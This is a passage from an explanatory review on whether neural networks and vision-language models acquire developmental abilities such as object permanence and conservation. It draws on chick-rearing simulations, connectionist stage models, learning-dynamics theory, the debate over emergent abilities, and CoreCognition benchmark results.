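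This weakens the case that genes must specify the layout of the visual system in detail, although the fact that a network can develop this way does not prove that a brain does. It is weaker evidence about object permanence, which the team did not test. Retinal waves fade and end but are never hidden, so a brain could learn from them that visible patterns move continuously, but hardly that a pattern still exists when it disappears.

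Perception could also explain how human infants respond to objects. *Perception of Object Persistence* (Bremner, Slater and Johnson, 2016) proposes that young infants perceive an object as persisting only when several cues indicate that it does, and that a few months later they need less support from such cues. On this account, an infant can look longer at an impossible event without reasoning from an innate principle about objects.

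### Networks raised in the same chambers

Justin Wood raised 35 chicks with a single object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks later recognised the object from 11 new viewpoint ranges, and Wood concluded at the time that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects. People are bad at guessing what a learner can extract from sparse experience, so the best test is to give a network what the chicks saw. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) later did this in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*.

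The team rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from an agent moving around in each version. They then trained networks on these images from random weights. A small network that learned by linking images close together in time went from 52.5% correct before training, near chance, to 77.2% afterwards. Almost all the networks of this kind also did well on the viewpoints where the chicks did well, and badly where the chicks did badly. The main scores came from a classifier that learned from labelled images, which the chicks never had. When the researchers removed the labels, four of five networks could still tell the familiar object from the new one.

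The laboratory then revised Wood's conclusion and now holds that a newborn brain needs only a general ability to learn from how images follow one another in time. Fast learning is not enough to infer innate knowledge, since even one object in a white box provided enough information to learn from.

Networks that have to act do much worse. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) tested artificial agents raised in virtual copies of the chambers. Only some imprinted, and agents with identical networks and surroundings learned widely different behaviour. Networks like those the agents used for vision can learn to recognise the object from recorded images, so the agents may have had trouble learning what to do.

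None of these experiments tested object permanence. A limited search in October 2026 found no network trained on the teleporting world. Training one would be worthwhile, provided its memory covers at least half a minute. A network that starts from random weights should learn to expect the natural outcome in the natural world and the teleport in the teleporting world. Researchers could then train a second network on simulated retinal waves, slow its learning sharply, and put it in the teleporting world. If it still expected objects to stay where they had disappeared, early learning followed by a critical period could explain the chicks' behaviour.

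### Learning from a child's point of view

At least some general learners seem to acquire object permanence in simple scenes. V-JEPA has no built-in concept of an object, and Garrido and colleagues took its high scores on simple animations as evidence that learning from ordinary video is enough. Its poor results on IntPhys 2 count against that conclusion.

The training videos might be the problem. V-JEPA trained partly on online tutorials, which are edited and filmed from an onlooker's viewpoint, whereas a child sees the same few rooms through their own eyes. Su and colleagues therefore trained a version of V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

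| Network | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts missing pixels | The same 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours of mixed video | 52% |

Training on video from a child's point of view did not help, but all four networks scored close to chance, so the test was too hard to show which kind of video networks learn more from. On the benchmark's main set of 506 pairs, random variation is about two points in either direction, so even the difference between 50% and 54% may be due to chance. Testing the head-camera network on the original IntPhys, where V-JEPA's training clearly made a difference, would be more informative.

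Su and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. SAYCam holds far less video than a child sees. Its 472 hours amount to about seven weeks at ten waking hours a day, and they come from three children, none younger than six months. The network also only watched, whereas a child can push a cup behind a box and feel that it is still there. Su and colleagues suspect that actions and movement are an important part of how children learn this, but their results do not test the idea because every network they compared learned from images alone.

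Aw and colleagues built a network that learned a good deal more from similar footage, though it also could not touch or act on anything. They trained it on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. In each example, the network received one frame and only 10% of a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the few visible patches of the second to work out what has moved.

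Once the network was trained, the researchers could get information about objects from it without training it further. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they moved one small patch of the cup in the input and had the network predict the resulting frame. Whatever moved with the patch counted as part of the same object. This method found objects about as well as some networks trained on people's labels. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

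The network also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another. The scoring was generous, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. The network therefore mainly had to move the right things in roughly the right way. V-JEPA 2 did equally well when trained on its usual videos but not when trained on the children's, which suggests that the learning method matters as well as the footage.

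This is good evidence that a general learner can pick out objects from a child's visual experience. It does not test object permanence, because a network that receives only two frames cannot retain information about something that disappeared earlier. Aw and colleagues leave this question for later work. They call their position "architectural nativism" because the designers supplied the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for querying the network, while the network learned everything else from video.

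### Starting with objects but not their behaviour

Designers can build in a way to divide a scene into objects and let the network learn how those objects behave. This is a compromise between learning everything and starting with built-in principles about objects.

Kevin Smith and colleagues took an early step towards this in 2019 with ADEPT, although they built in physics as well. A network converted each object in an animation into a rough description of its type, position and motion. A physics engine then simulated several possible continuations, allowing a small chance of odd events. If the next frame fitted none of them well, ADEPT's measure of surprise rose. An object behind a wall stayed in the simulation until the evidence contradicted its presence, so object permanence was built in rather than learned.

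Luis Piloto and colleagues published PLATO, a model without a physics engine, in 2022. It received each video frame along with masks showing which pixels belonged to which object. It converted each object into a short list of numbers and learned from animations to predict how those lists would change. In tests of five principles, including persistence and solidity, its prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones. This effect appeared after training on as little as 28 hours of animation.

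To test whether representing objects separately mattered, Piloto and colleagues also trained networks that represented the whole frame as a single list. These networks did much worse on the same tests after the same training. PLATO's designers gave it a separate place in memory for each object, but it had to learn what to expect of an object it could no longer see. Interalia Magazine's *Researchers trained an AI model to ‘think’ like a baby* presents PLATO as approaching its task with an infant's assumptions, including that a hidden object continues to exist, though the designers had not programmed in that assumption as a rule.

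A memory with a reserved place for the ball still makes it much easier to learn that the ball persists, because the network never has to discover that the thing that rolled behind the wall is the same thing that came out. Children don't receive masks marking out each object, and many later object-centred networks try to do without them too. These networks use slots, a fixed number of short lists of numbers that compete to account for different parts of the picture. If this works well, one slot represents the ball and another represents the wall.

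V-JEPA has no slots, so its results on simple animations suggest that slots are not strictly necessary. Slots may still reduce the data needed or make the knowledge easier to reuse, and the comparison of PLATO with whole-frame versions of itself is evidence that they do in simple scenes. Joseph and colleagues' finding that V-JEPA 2 has separate representations for separate tasks is consistent with these benefits, because a network without slots has no obvious place to keep one record of each object. Aw and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, in which a network works out what belongs to one object by predicting what will move together. Researchers could test whether combining that ability with a longer memory is enough for object permanence.

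### Evolution as a form of training

Even if chicks do hatch expecting objects to persist, evolution may have produced that expectation through a process similar to training. Over many generations, animals that lost track of food, predators or their mothers whenever something blocked their view would have left fewer descendants. Pandey, Lee and colleagues also compare learning to evolution, describing learning within a lifetime as a process of variation and selection.

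Aw and colleagues apply the idea to the Bitter Lesson, Richard Sutton's argument that researchers gain little in the long run by building human knowledge into machines. They accept that learning is enough when data are plentiful, but think a learner with only a child's experience needs some built-in structure. An earlier search could have produced that structure, as evolution may have done for animals.

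The size of the genome limits how much evolution can build into the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds at most about six billion bits. The brain has 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections, so genes cannot list the connections one by one, as a file of network weights does. They have to encode compact instructions for growing a brain, and a rule such as "keep attending to the place where an object disappeared" is a much better candidate for such an instruction than a detailed theory of physics.

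The reply from evolution is convincing against the claim that object permanence could not come from experience of any kind. It does not show that a network can learn object permanence from a few hundred hours of video, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. But it does make the usual comparison between a newly hatched chick and a network with random weights seem unfair. The chick inherits the results of evolution, so it has more in common with a network that has already been trained for a long time and is now meeting a new environment.

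Even then, the chicks in the teleporting world differ from an ordinary trained network, whose weights keep changing if training continues. Wood and colleagues suggest that designers could copy the chicks by giving networks a "prenatal" phase of training on patterns like retinal waves, followed by a critical period that protects what they have learned. This could stop a network from unlearning object permanence when its data are misleading, but it would also make an early mistake hard to correct.

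## How gradual learning can produce sudden stages

Stage theory holds that children's thinking changes abruptly, but training changes a network's weights a little at a time. In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists built small networks to test whether slow learning could reproduce what Piaget had observed. These networks received hand-coded descriptions instead of pictures or text, and one had only 26 units. They cannot show what current models have learned about objects, but they are simple enough for researchers to work out why an ability seems to appear suddenly.

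### Strong enough to look but too weak to reach

Infants look longer at impossible events from about three and a half months but don't retrieve hidden toys until about eight months, perhaps because younger infants cannot yet combine the actions required. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tested this explanation by first teaching infants the necessary action.

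In one of their experiments, 12 seven-month-olds learned to push a button that dropped a ledge, which made any toy on it slide down to them. The researchers lowered a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the ledge and counted how often the infants pushed the button in seven trials with each screen.

| Average pushes out of seven | Toy on the ledge | No toy |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent screen | 4.7 | 2.9 |
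| Opaque screen | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The infants pushed the button more often when they could see a toy, but a toy that had gone out of sight about two seconds earlier made almost no difference to how often they pushed. Trouble with combining actions cannot explain this contrast (p < 0.003), because the button was just as easy to push with either screen. The result applies only to infants who learned to use the button, because nine others did not complete the training.

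Munakata and colleagues propose that knowledge of hidden objects comes in degrees. In the kind of network they describe, a lower layer registers what is visible, and a higher layer receives input from the lower layer and from its own previous state. When a screen hides a ball, the lower layer no longer registers it, but the higher layer can keep a trace of it and predict that it will reappear when the screen moves. A wrong prediction makes the infant look longer, much as it raises V-JEPA's surprise score. With experience, the connections that maintain the trace grow stronger.

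Suppose the trace's strength grows by 0.1 a month from birth, and looking longer requires a strength of 0.35 while reaching requires 0.8. The infant will begin to look longer at three and a half months and to reach at eight months. Each ability will seem to arrive suddenly, although the trace has grown steadily.

These numbers are invented to fit the ages, which shows a weakness in the theory. It can accommodate almost any order of success unless someone measures the thresholds independently. But the theory explains well why five-month-olds reach for objects in the dark. A cloth gives the infant visual evidence that no toy is present, which competes with a weak trace, whereas darkness gives none.

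Munakata and colleagues accept that an innate principle combined with a slowly improving memory could also explain the results. They object that such a theory doesn't explain why memory improves, whereas in their network it improves through learning. That is a reason to prefer their theory of development, but it does not rule out the other.

### Learning to use a balance scale

Piaget and Inhelder also showed children a scale with weights on pegs and asked which side would go down. The answer depends on torque, the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre. Three weights at distance 2 have a torque of 6, and two weights at distance 4 have a torque of 8, so the side with fewer weights goes down. In 1976 Robert Siegler described children's answers with four rules:

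- Rule I: compare only the number of weights.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and use distance only if they are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both, but guess or muddle through when they conflict.
- Rule IV: compare the torques, which only a minority of adolescents and adults do.

James McClelland built a network for this task and described it in *Parallel distributed processing* (1989). Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, explain how it works. The network has 20 input units, ten for each side of the scale. Five of the ten represent the number of weights, from one to five, and the other five represent their distance, also from one to five. The weight inputs feed two hidden units and the distance inputs feed two others. All four hidden units feed two outputs, one for each side. The researchers count the answer as "left side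 down" if the left output is above 2/3, "right side down" if it is below 1/3, and "balance" if it is in between.

After each example, the program adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Even so, the network's answers fit Rule I for a period and then Rule II, although nobody programmed in either rule. The cutoffs help explain this. As the network learns about distance, its left output on a particular problem might rise smoothly from 0.5 to 0.8, but its answer stays at "balance" until the output passes 2/3. Because many problems depend on the same two hidden units for distance, their answers tend to change at around the same time.

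The training set led the network to learn about weight first. McClelland included all 625 combinations of weights and distances, plus nine extra copies of each of the 125 in which the distances were equal. Distance was therefore irrelevant in 1,250 of the 1,750 examples. Children may also see more cases of this kind, but Schapiro and McClelland say it is unclear whether that is why children attend to weight first.

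### A network that grows as it learns conservation

Thomas Shultz used cascade-correlation, a method that adds hidden units during training when the network needs them, so the network's structure changes as well as its connections. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) applied it to the balance scale in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*. Shultz (1998) then applied it to conservation in *A computational analysis of conservation*. A shorter paper, *A Generative Neural Network Analysis of Conservation*, gives many of the details.

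The inputs described two rows of objects by length and density and identified what had happened to one of them. The network had to say how the rows compared in number. For a row of four objects, the possible changes looked like this:

| Change | Length | Density | Number (length × density) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Add one object | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Remove one object | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
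| Spread the row out | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Push the row together | 1.33 | 3 | 4 |

Because the training problems included additions and removals, the network could not succeed by always answering "the same". It also did well on the quarter of the problems that Shultz had kept out of training.

The network matched several findings about children besides eventually answering correctly. It solved problems with small numbers before problems with large ones, and for a time it judged the longer row to have more. Young children sometimes conserve while a screen hides the rearranged row, then change their minds when they see it. When Shultz removed the information about how the rearranged row looked, the network also conserved more often early in training. It also learned about countable objects before continuous amounts such as water, but that match is less impressive because Shultz had represented continuous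 amounts by adding random noise to the answers.

The experiment on length is the most informative. In the original training, adding an object made a row longer without changing its density, so length was a good clue to number. When Shultz kept the length constant and let the density change, the bias towards longer rows did not appear. Children may therefore judge by length because it is usually a good guide, not because they are generally unable to reason about quantity.

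This network had a much easier task than the vision-language models in ConservationBench. Its input included the length, the density and the kind of change, so it did not have to count coins or notice an extra one. The held-out problems used the same four changes as the training problems, so success on them is little evidence of how the network would handle something new, such as a row bent into a circle.

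Shultz (1998) attributes sudden jumps in conservation performance to new internal representations of the changes made to the objects. Unlike McClelland's network, Shultz's adds units as it learns, and each addition is a discrete step that can cause such a jump.

### What counts as a real jump

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, rebuilt McClelland's balance-scale network and found no evidence of stage transitions. They used tests based on catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how smooth changes in causes can produce sudden changes in effects. For example, steadily heated water turns to steam when it reaches its boiling point.

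Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, had proposed these tests as a way to settle arguments about Piaget's stages. They relied mainly on a model called the cusp:

Z³ − YZ − X = 0

Z is the behaviour, and X and Y are the conditions that control it. If Y is zero, Z changes continuously with X. If Y is 3, the equation becomes X = Z³ − 3Z, which has three solutions for Z whenever X is between −2 and 2. The middle solution is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop, so the behaviour settles at the upper or lower one.

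Suppose that X rises slowly from −5. Z stays on the lower branch until X reaches 2, where that branch ends and Z jumps from −1 to 2. If X then falls, Z stays on the upper branch until X reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. Z jumps at a different value of X when X rises than when X falls, which is called hysteresis. In an example by the mathematician Christopher Zeeman, a frightened dog needs a lot of provocation before it attacks, but once it has started, it continues even as its anger fades.

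Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight signs of such a transition, called catastrophe flags. Five occur while two stable states are available:

- Bimodality: test scores cluster around two values.
- Inaccessibility: intermediate scores are rare or absent.
- Sudden jump: a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour.
- Hysteresis: the change back happens at a different point.
- Divergence: a tiny initial difference leads to very different outcomes.

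The other three can appear before the jump. As a transition approaches, behaviour becomes more variable, reacts more strongly to disturbances and takes longer to settle afterwards.

Van der Maas and Molenaar replotted Peter Bentler's conservation scores from 560 children aged 4 to 8. The scores formed two peaks with few children in between, which clearly shows the first flag of a sudden transition. Van der Maas and Molenaar warn that a continuous process that speeds up and then slows down could produce the same two peaks, so researchers should look for several flags together.

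Jansen and van der Maas tested for hysteresis in 2001 with 314 children aged 6 to 10. They used balance-scale problems with equal weights, gradually increasing the difference in distance and then reducing it again. A child with graded sensitivity to distance should start and stop answering correctly at the same difference, whereas a child with hysteresis should keep answering correctly at a smaller difference than the one that first produced a correct answer. Schapiro and McClelland gave the original network the same test and then an extended version.

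| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump, then correct to the end | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Starts and stops at the same difference | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The original network's scores had two peaks, but the critics were right that it showed neither hysteresis nor sudden jumps. It could hardly have shown either, since nothing in it changed during the test. The extended network has random noise in its units, and after each answer it adjusts its attention to weight and distance to make that answer more definite. Its recent answers therefore influence the next one, which is enough to produce hysteresis.

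The critics had treated hysteresis as sufficient evidence of a discontinuity. Schapiro and McClelland reply that their network produced hysteresis through small, continuous adjustments, so children might too. Their case about hysteresis is good, because it occurred in only seven children and usually covered only one or two steps. Some of the children's 26 sudden jumps may also have been unrelated to distance, because nine children produced the same pattern in a control test where only the shade of the weights changed.

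Their network matches children less well on the size of the changes. A score of 1 on the tests before and after this sequence corresponded to Rule I, and a score of 4 to Rule II. Among children who started at 1 and improved, about 43% went straight to 4 or higher, compared with 11% of the network's test sessions. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that some children made large changes and may have used explicit rules. The data seem to fit a mixture of gradual and abrupt learners better than either theory alone.

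Raijmakers and colleagues also objected that such networks learn links between particular inputs and responses rather than the rules that Piaget's followers had in mind. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) repeat the worry that networks may learn only associations that depend on the context of their examples, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had a similar complaint. This objection is separate from the issue of abruptness, because a network could learn a narrow association suddenly or a general concept slowly.

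### Long waits and quick rises

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives exactly when a simple network learns each thing it learns. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. It has two layers of connections and is linear, meaning each unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

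The training data contain patterns, or groups of properties that tend to go together. For example, animals can move and plants cannot. Singular value decomposition, a mathematical technique, separates these patterns and gives each one a strength, s. Broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, are stronger than narrow ones, such as bird versus fish, because they account for more of the data.

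In the simplest case, a pattern passes through one connection in each layer, with weights w₁ and w₂. The network's grasp of the pattern is their product, a = w₁w₂, and it has fully learned the pattern when a equals s. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight:

- T × (rate of change of w₁) = w₂(s − a)
- T × (rate of change of w₂) = w₁(s − a)

T is a constant that sets the timescale. If the two weights start out equal, the equations combine into one:

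rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)/T

Learning is slow at first because a is tiny, and slow at the end because s − a is tiny. In between it is fast. The solution is an S-shaped curve, where a₀ is the starting value of a:

a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a₀)

Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern, t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001 and s = 2, this is (T/4) ln 1,999, or about 1.90T. The same method gives the other values:

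| Strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35T | 1.90T | 2.45T |
| 1 | 2.35T | 3.45T | 4.55T |
| 0.5 | 4.02T | 6.21T | 8.41T |

The network learns the strongest pattern first, and it makes little visible progress on each pattern before the rise begins. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2T/s whatever the starting value a₀, but the wait before it is longer when a₀ is smaller. If a₀ is a thousand times smaller, the pattern of strength 1 reaches its halfway point at 6.91T instead of 3.45T, while the rise still takes 2.2T. Learning therefore looks more abrupt when the initial weights are smaller, because the same rise follows a longer wait.

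By contrast, a network with one layer of connections learns at a rate of (s − a)/T, so it learns fastest at the start. Starting from zero, it reaches the halfway point of every pattern at about 0.69T, regardless of the pattern's strength. The long waits and separate rises therefore come from having two layers, because each weight changes slowly while the other is small.

Saxe and colleagues also explain why a learner can temporarily get worse. Once the network can tell animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, it treats a canary and a salmon alike, so it begins to predict that salmon can fly. It stops doing so when it learns to tell birds from fish. Children have similar false beliefs that nobody is likely to have taught them, such as that worms have bones. One-layer networks never make this temporary error.

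However, this is still not a true jump by the standard of catastrophe theory. Van der Maas and Molenaar say that a related family of growth equations produces only acceleration. Saxe and colleagues' equation has a single stable end point for a given s, so it cannot produce hysteresis. But it can easily produce two peaks in the distribution of scores. If a researcher tested many copies of the network at random times up to 10T, only 22% would be between 10% and 90% of the way through learning a pattern of strength 1.

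Stage theory requires a sudden rise in success and a new way of reasoning afterward, but it does not obviously require hysteresis. The linear network shows the sudden rise and learns a distinction it lacked before. This answers the objection that learning in small increments must look gradual, though it does not show that children's stages arise in this way.

The exact solution also depends on slow learning, small initial weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. More seriously, a linear network cannot multiply its inputs, so it could not calculate the number of objects in Shultz's rows from their length and density. The theory explains the timing of learning better than it explains conservation. However, Saxe and colleagues show that a nonlinear network from earlier work passed through a similar sequence, first separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and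 finally individual items.

### Sudden changes inside transformers

Larger networks also change abruptly in some respects during training. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer's attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the next word will be the same as it was then. If a story has already mentioned Anna Petrov, an induction head helps the model predict "Petrov" the next time it reads "Anna". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that these heads form during a short period early in training, just as the model's ability to use earlier text improves sharply.

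*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, looks for stages without relying on test scores. It tracks degeneracy, the extent to which small changes to a network's weights leave its error the same. The researchers estimate degeneracy with the local learning coefficient, which they compare with the structure and behaviour of transformers throughout training.

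The network with two weights illustrates why degeneracy might reveal a stage. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves their product at zero, so the error stays the same. After the network learns the pattern, changing either weight alone increases the error. Only coordinated changes, such as doubling one weight and halving the other, leave the error unchanged. Degeneracy can therefore change when the network acquires something new, whatever test the researcher uses. Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence of a fundamental link between degeneracy and development.

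### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

A different kind of jump appears when researchers compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This is like comparing different children, whereas induction heads appear within a single model as it learns.

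In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten words and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability for each word | Probability for the whole answer |
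|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Steady improvement on single words looks like no progress for a long time and then like a breakthrough. Multiple-choice questions can have the same effect. A model that gives "the same" a probability of 36% and the other two answers 32% each will choose "the same". If training lowers that figure to 32% and raises "more" to 36%, the model's answer changes, although its probabilities have barely changed. The cutoffs in McClelland's network and the thresholds for looking and reaching work the same way.

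Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. Their argument remains influential. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that accuracy can jump while underlying measures, such as the probability of each token, change smoothly and predictably.

Others think the argument goes too far. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" when the measure changes. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that most measures in a large collection of language tasks showed no emergence, but the survey questions this analysis because it counted a result as emergent only if it passed a very demanding threshold.

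Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some discontinuities could be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) does this using continuous internal measures instead of accuracy, and still reports discontinuous behaviour. This is better evidence of an abrupt change than a jump in test scores, though it comes from small models.

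A smooth average can also hide sudden learning. If Saxe and colleagues' network had to learn a thousand patterns of different strengths, it would learn each at a different time. Its total error could fall quite smoothly even though it learned each pattern suddenly. A language model's average error over billions of words is therefore a poor guide to whether the model learned a particular concept gradually. To find out, researchers need a continuous measure of how well the model has learned that concept.

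The published conservation scores are not enough to tell whether models acquire conservation suddenly or gradually. In ConservationBench, strict pairwise accuracy rose sharply between the two largest Qwen3-VL models, but the larger had about four times as many parameters, with no model between them. Scoring by pairs could also make a smooth improvement look sharper, as scoring whole answers does.

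A better experiment would save copies of one vision-language model throughout training and record the probability each copy gives to the right answer, separately for conservation items and controls. If the model first learns that "the same" is usually a good answer, its results should improve on the conservation items and get worse on the controls. Its results on the controls should recover only when it learns to tell the two kinds of event apart, just as the linear network stops predicting that salmon can fly once it has learned the difference between birds and fish.

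## Whether large models follow the human order of stages

Stage theory claims that abilities appear suddenly, that they appear in a fixed order, and that early ones support later ones. A network could learn every ability suddenly but in an order that no child follows. Researchers have tested the claims about order and support on large models by giving the models many tasks arranged by the age at which children usually pass them.

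A fixed order would rule out most combinations of success and failure. If permanence always comes before conservation, a model could have neither, only permanence, or both, but not only conservation. With twelve abilities, a strict order allows only 13 of the 4,096 (2¹²) possible combinations. But models get percentage scores rather than a pass or fail on each ability, so one may score higher on conservation than on permanence just because the conservation questions were easier.

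### Twelve abilities and 230 models

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues tested 230 vision-language models on CoreCognition, a benchmark with 1,503 multiple-choice questions about 12 abilities. They assigned nine of the abilities to Piaget's sensorimotor and concrete operational stages and the other three (understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use) to the formal operational stage. They treated the preoperational stage as a transition with no distinct abilities.

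For each ability, the team devised 5 to 10 general scenarios, which annotators turned into questions with pictures or videos. One scenario for object permanence is a video of the cup-shuffling game, in which the model has to locate the ball. The annotators tried to write questions that nobody could answer from the text alone. Each model answered every question several times with the options in a different order, so that it would gain no advantage by always choosing the first option.

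The table gives some of the results. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all have successors.

| | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Sensorimotor | 88.10% | 52.86% | 57.03% | 74.14% |
| Perspective-taking | Concrete operational | 91.99% | 43.06% | 55.21% | 73.77% |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 88.89% | 69.97% | 78.38% | 76.74% |
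| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 81.98% | 85.20% | 87.54% | 34.68% |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 87.72% | 77.51% | 85.13% | 58.33% |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 91.87% | 96.91% | 98.16% | 91.59% |
| Mean of all 12 abilities | | 86.98% | 69.25% | 74.91% | 67.88% |

GPT-4o and o1 did better than people on tool use and intentions but far worse on permanence and perspective-taking. The best model overall, o1, scored 12.07 points below people according to the paper's table, though the figure in its text is 15.91. Li and colleagues see the uneven results as a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

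The scores also reverse Piaget's order for object permanence and conservation. Of the 30 models in the paper's main table, 25 scored higher on conservation than on permanence, while people scored almost the same on both. This is weak evidence that the models acquired conservation first. A habit of answering "the same" could have raised their conservation scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 81.68% on conservation here, but answered only 17.32% of the matched pairs in ConservationBench correctly. The cup game also requires state tracking as well as permanence. Adults know that a ball under a cup still exists, yet they missed about one permanence question in eight.

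The stage labels are also open to dispute. Piaget described infants in their second year using a stick to pull a toy closer, which is tool use long before the formal operational stage. Luo and colleagues, in their essay on growing AI like a child, say that children understand intentions no earlier than 6 or 7. But in a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, 18-month-olds gave an adult the food she seemed to like, even if they disliked it themselves. Simple tool use and an understanding of simple desires could reasonably count as early abilities, which would make the models' order look much less like a reversal.

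### Early abilities as foundations

Abilities may support one another because later ones reuse earlier ones. Luo and colleagues argue that conservation prepares children for abstract arithmetic, and that working out what another person can see prepares them to work out what that person intends. A model that learns advanced skills without these foundations may perform much worse when the details of a task change. This argument assumes that models build complex abilities from simple ones as people do, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to achieve advanced reasoning.

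Li and colleagues looked for evidence that early abilities support later ones by measuring how abilities correlate across models. If permanence supports later abilities, models that are good at permanence should tend to be good at those too. Some late abilities correlated with each other above 0.65. But permanence, continuity and spatial understanding correlated only weakly with most later abilities, as did perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics. The team concluded that early abilities don't support later ones in the models as they do in people.

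Their main table suggests another explanation. Seven of its 30 models, including InternVL3-78B, have roughly the opposite profile from GPT-4o. All seven scored between 24% and 35% on intentions, while no other model scored below 51%. The correlation between permanence and intentions is about −0.57 across all 30 models, but about 0.46 among the seven and 0.44 among the other 23. Combining the groups hides a moderate positive relationship within each. The full set of 230 models may contain the same mixture, in which case the weak correlations are poor evidence about whether one ability supports another.

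It is unclear why the models split this way. Most of the seven are open models with extra training in reasoning, but o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have that training and are in the larger group. The gap is so clean that it seems as likely to come from how the team ran or scored the models as from what the models understand.

Noise also weakens measured correlations. If 70% of the variation in each of two scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.5 will be measured as 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

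In the same paper, however, scores on most of the 12 abilities predicted how well the models did on most of 26 public benchmarks. The exceptions were two abilities, perspective-taking and intuitive physics. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that advanced reasoning depends on core knowledge. It could equally mean that some models are better at nearly everything because they had more or better training.

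Correlations between finished models can't show whether one ability supports another. To test this, a researcher could give one copy of a model extra training on hidden objects and another copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, then compare their later progress in mechanical reasoning. Both papers recommend deliberately teaching models core knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest doing so before large-scale training, but they did not try it.

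### Larger models and reversed questions

Li and colleagues also fitted a straight line to score against model size for each ability. For seven of the nine earlier abilities, scores improved significantly less with size than for the formal operational ones. The exceptions were perceptual constancy (knowing that an object can look different without having changed) and understanding how one category can contain another. Larger models did worse on perspective-taking. Training in reasoning made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities.

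A short description of the relevant concept helped more, raising accuracy by over 6 points. The team suggests that the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. The description could also give away the answer, since a reminder that hidden objects still exist rules out any option in which they have vanished.

To test whether models relied on shortcuts, the team used concept hacking. For 45 benchmark questions, they made a second version of the picture or video that reversed the right answer while keeping the wording the same. For example, a bridge in a photograph seems to narrow as it stretches away, although its width is constant. In a reversed version, the bridge would actually narrow. A model that knows how distance affects appearance should get both versions right, while one that has memorised the usual answer about bridges will get only the ordinary version right. A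 model that assumes the bridge is shaped as it appears will get only the reversed version right. Li and colleagues count this last result as a lack of core knowledge, because the model was right for the wrong reason.

Many models failed in one of these two ways. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary versions but scored below chance on the reversed ones. Others did the opposite. Most models scored above chance on both versions but worse than people. People did equally well on the two versions, but almost no model did.

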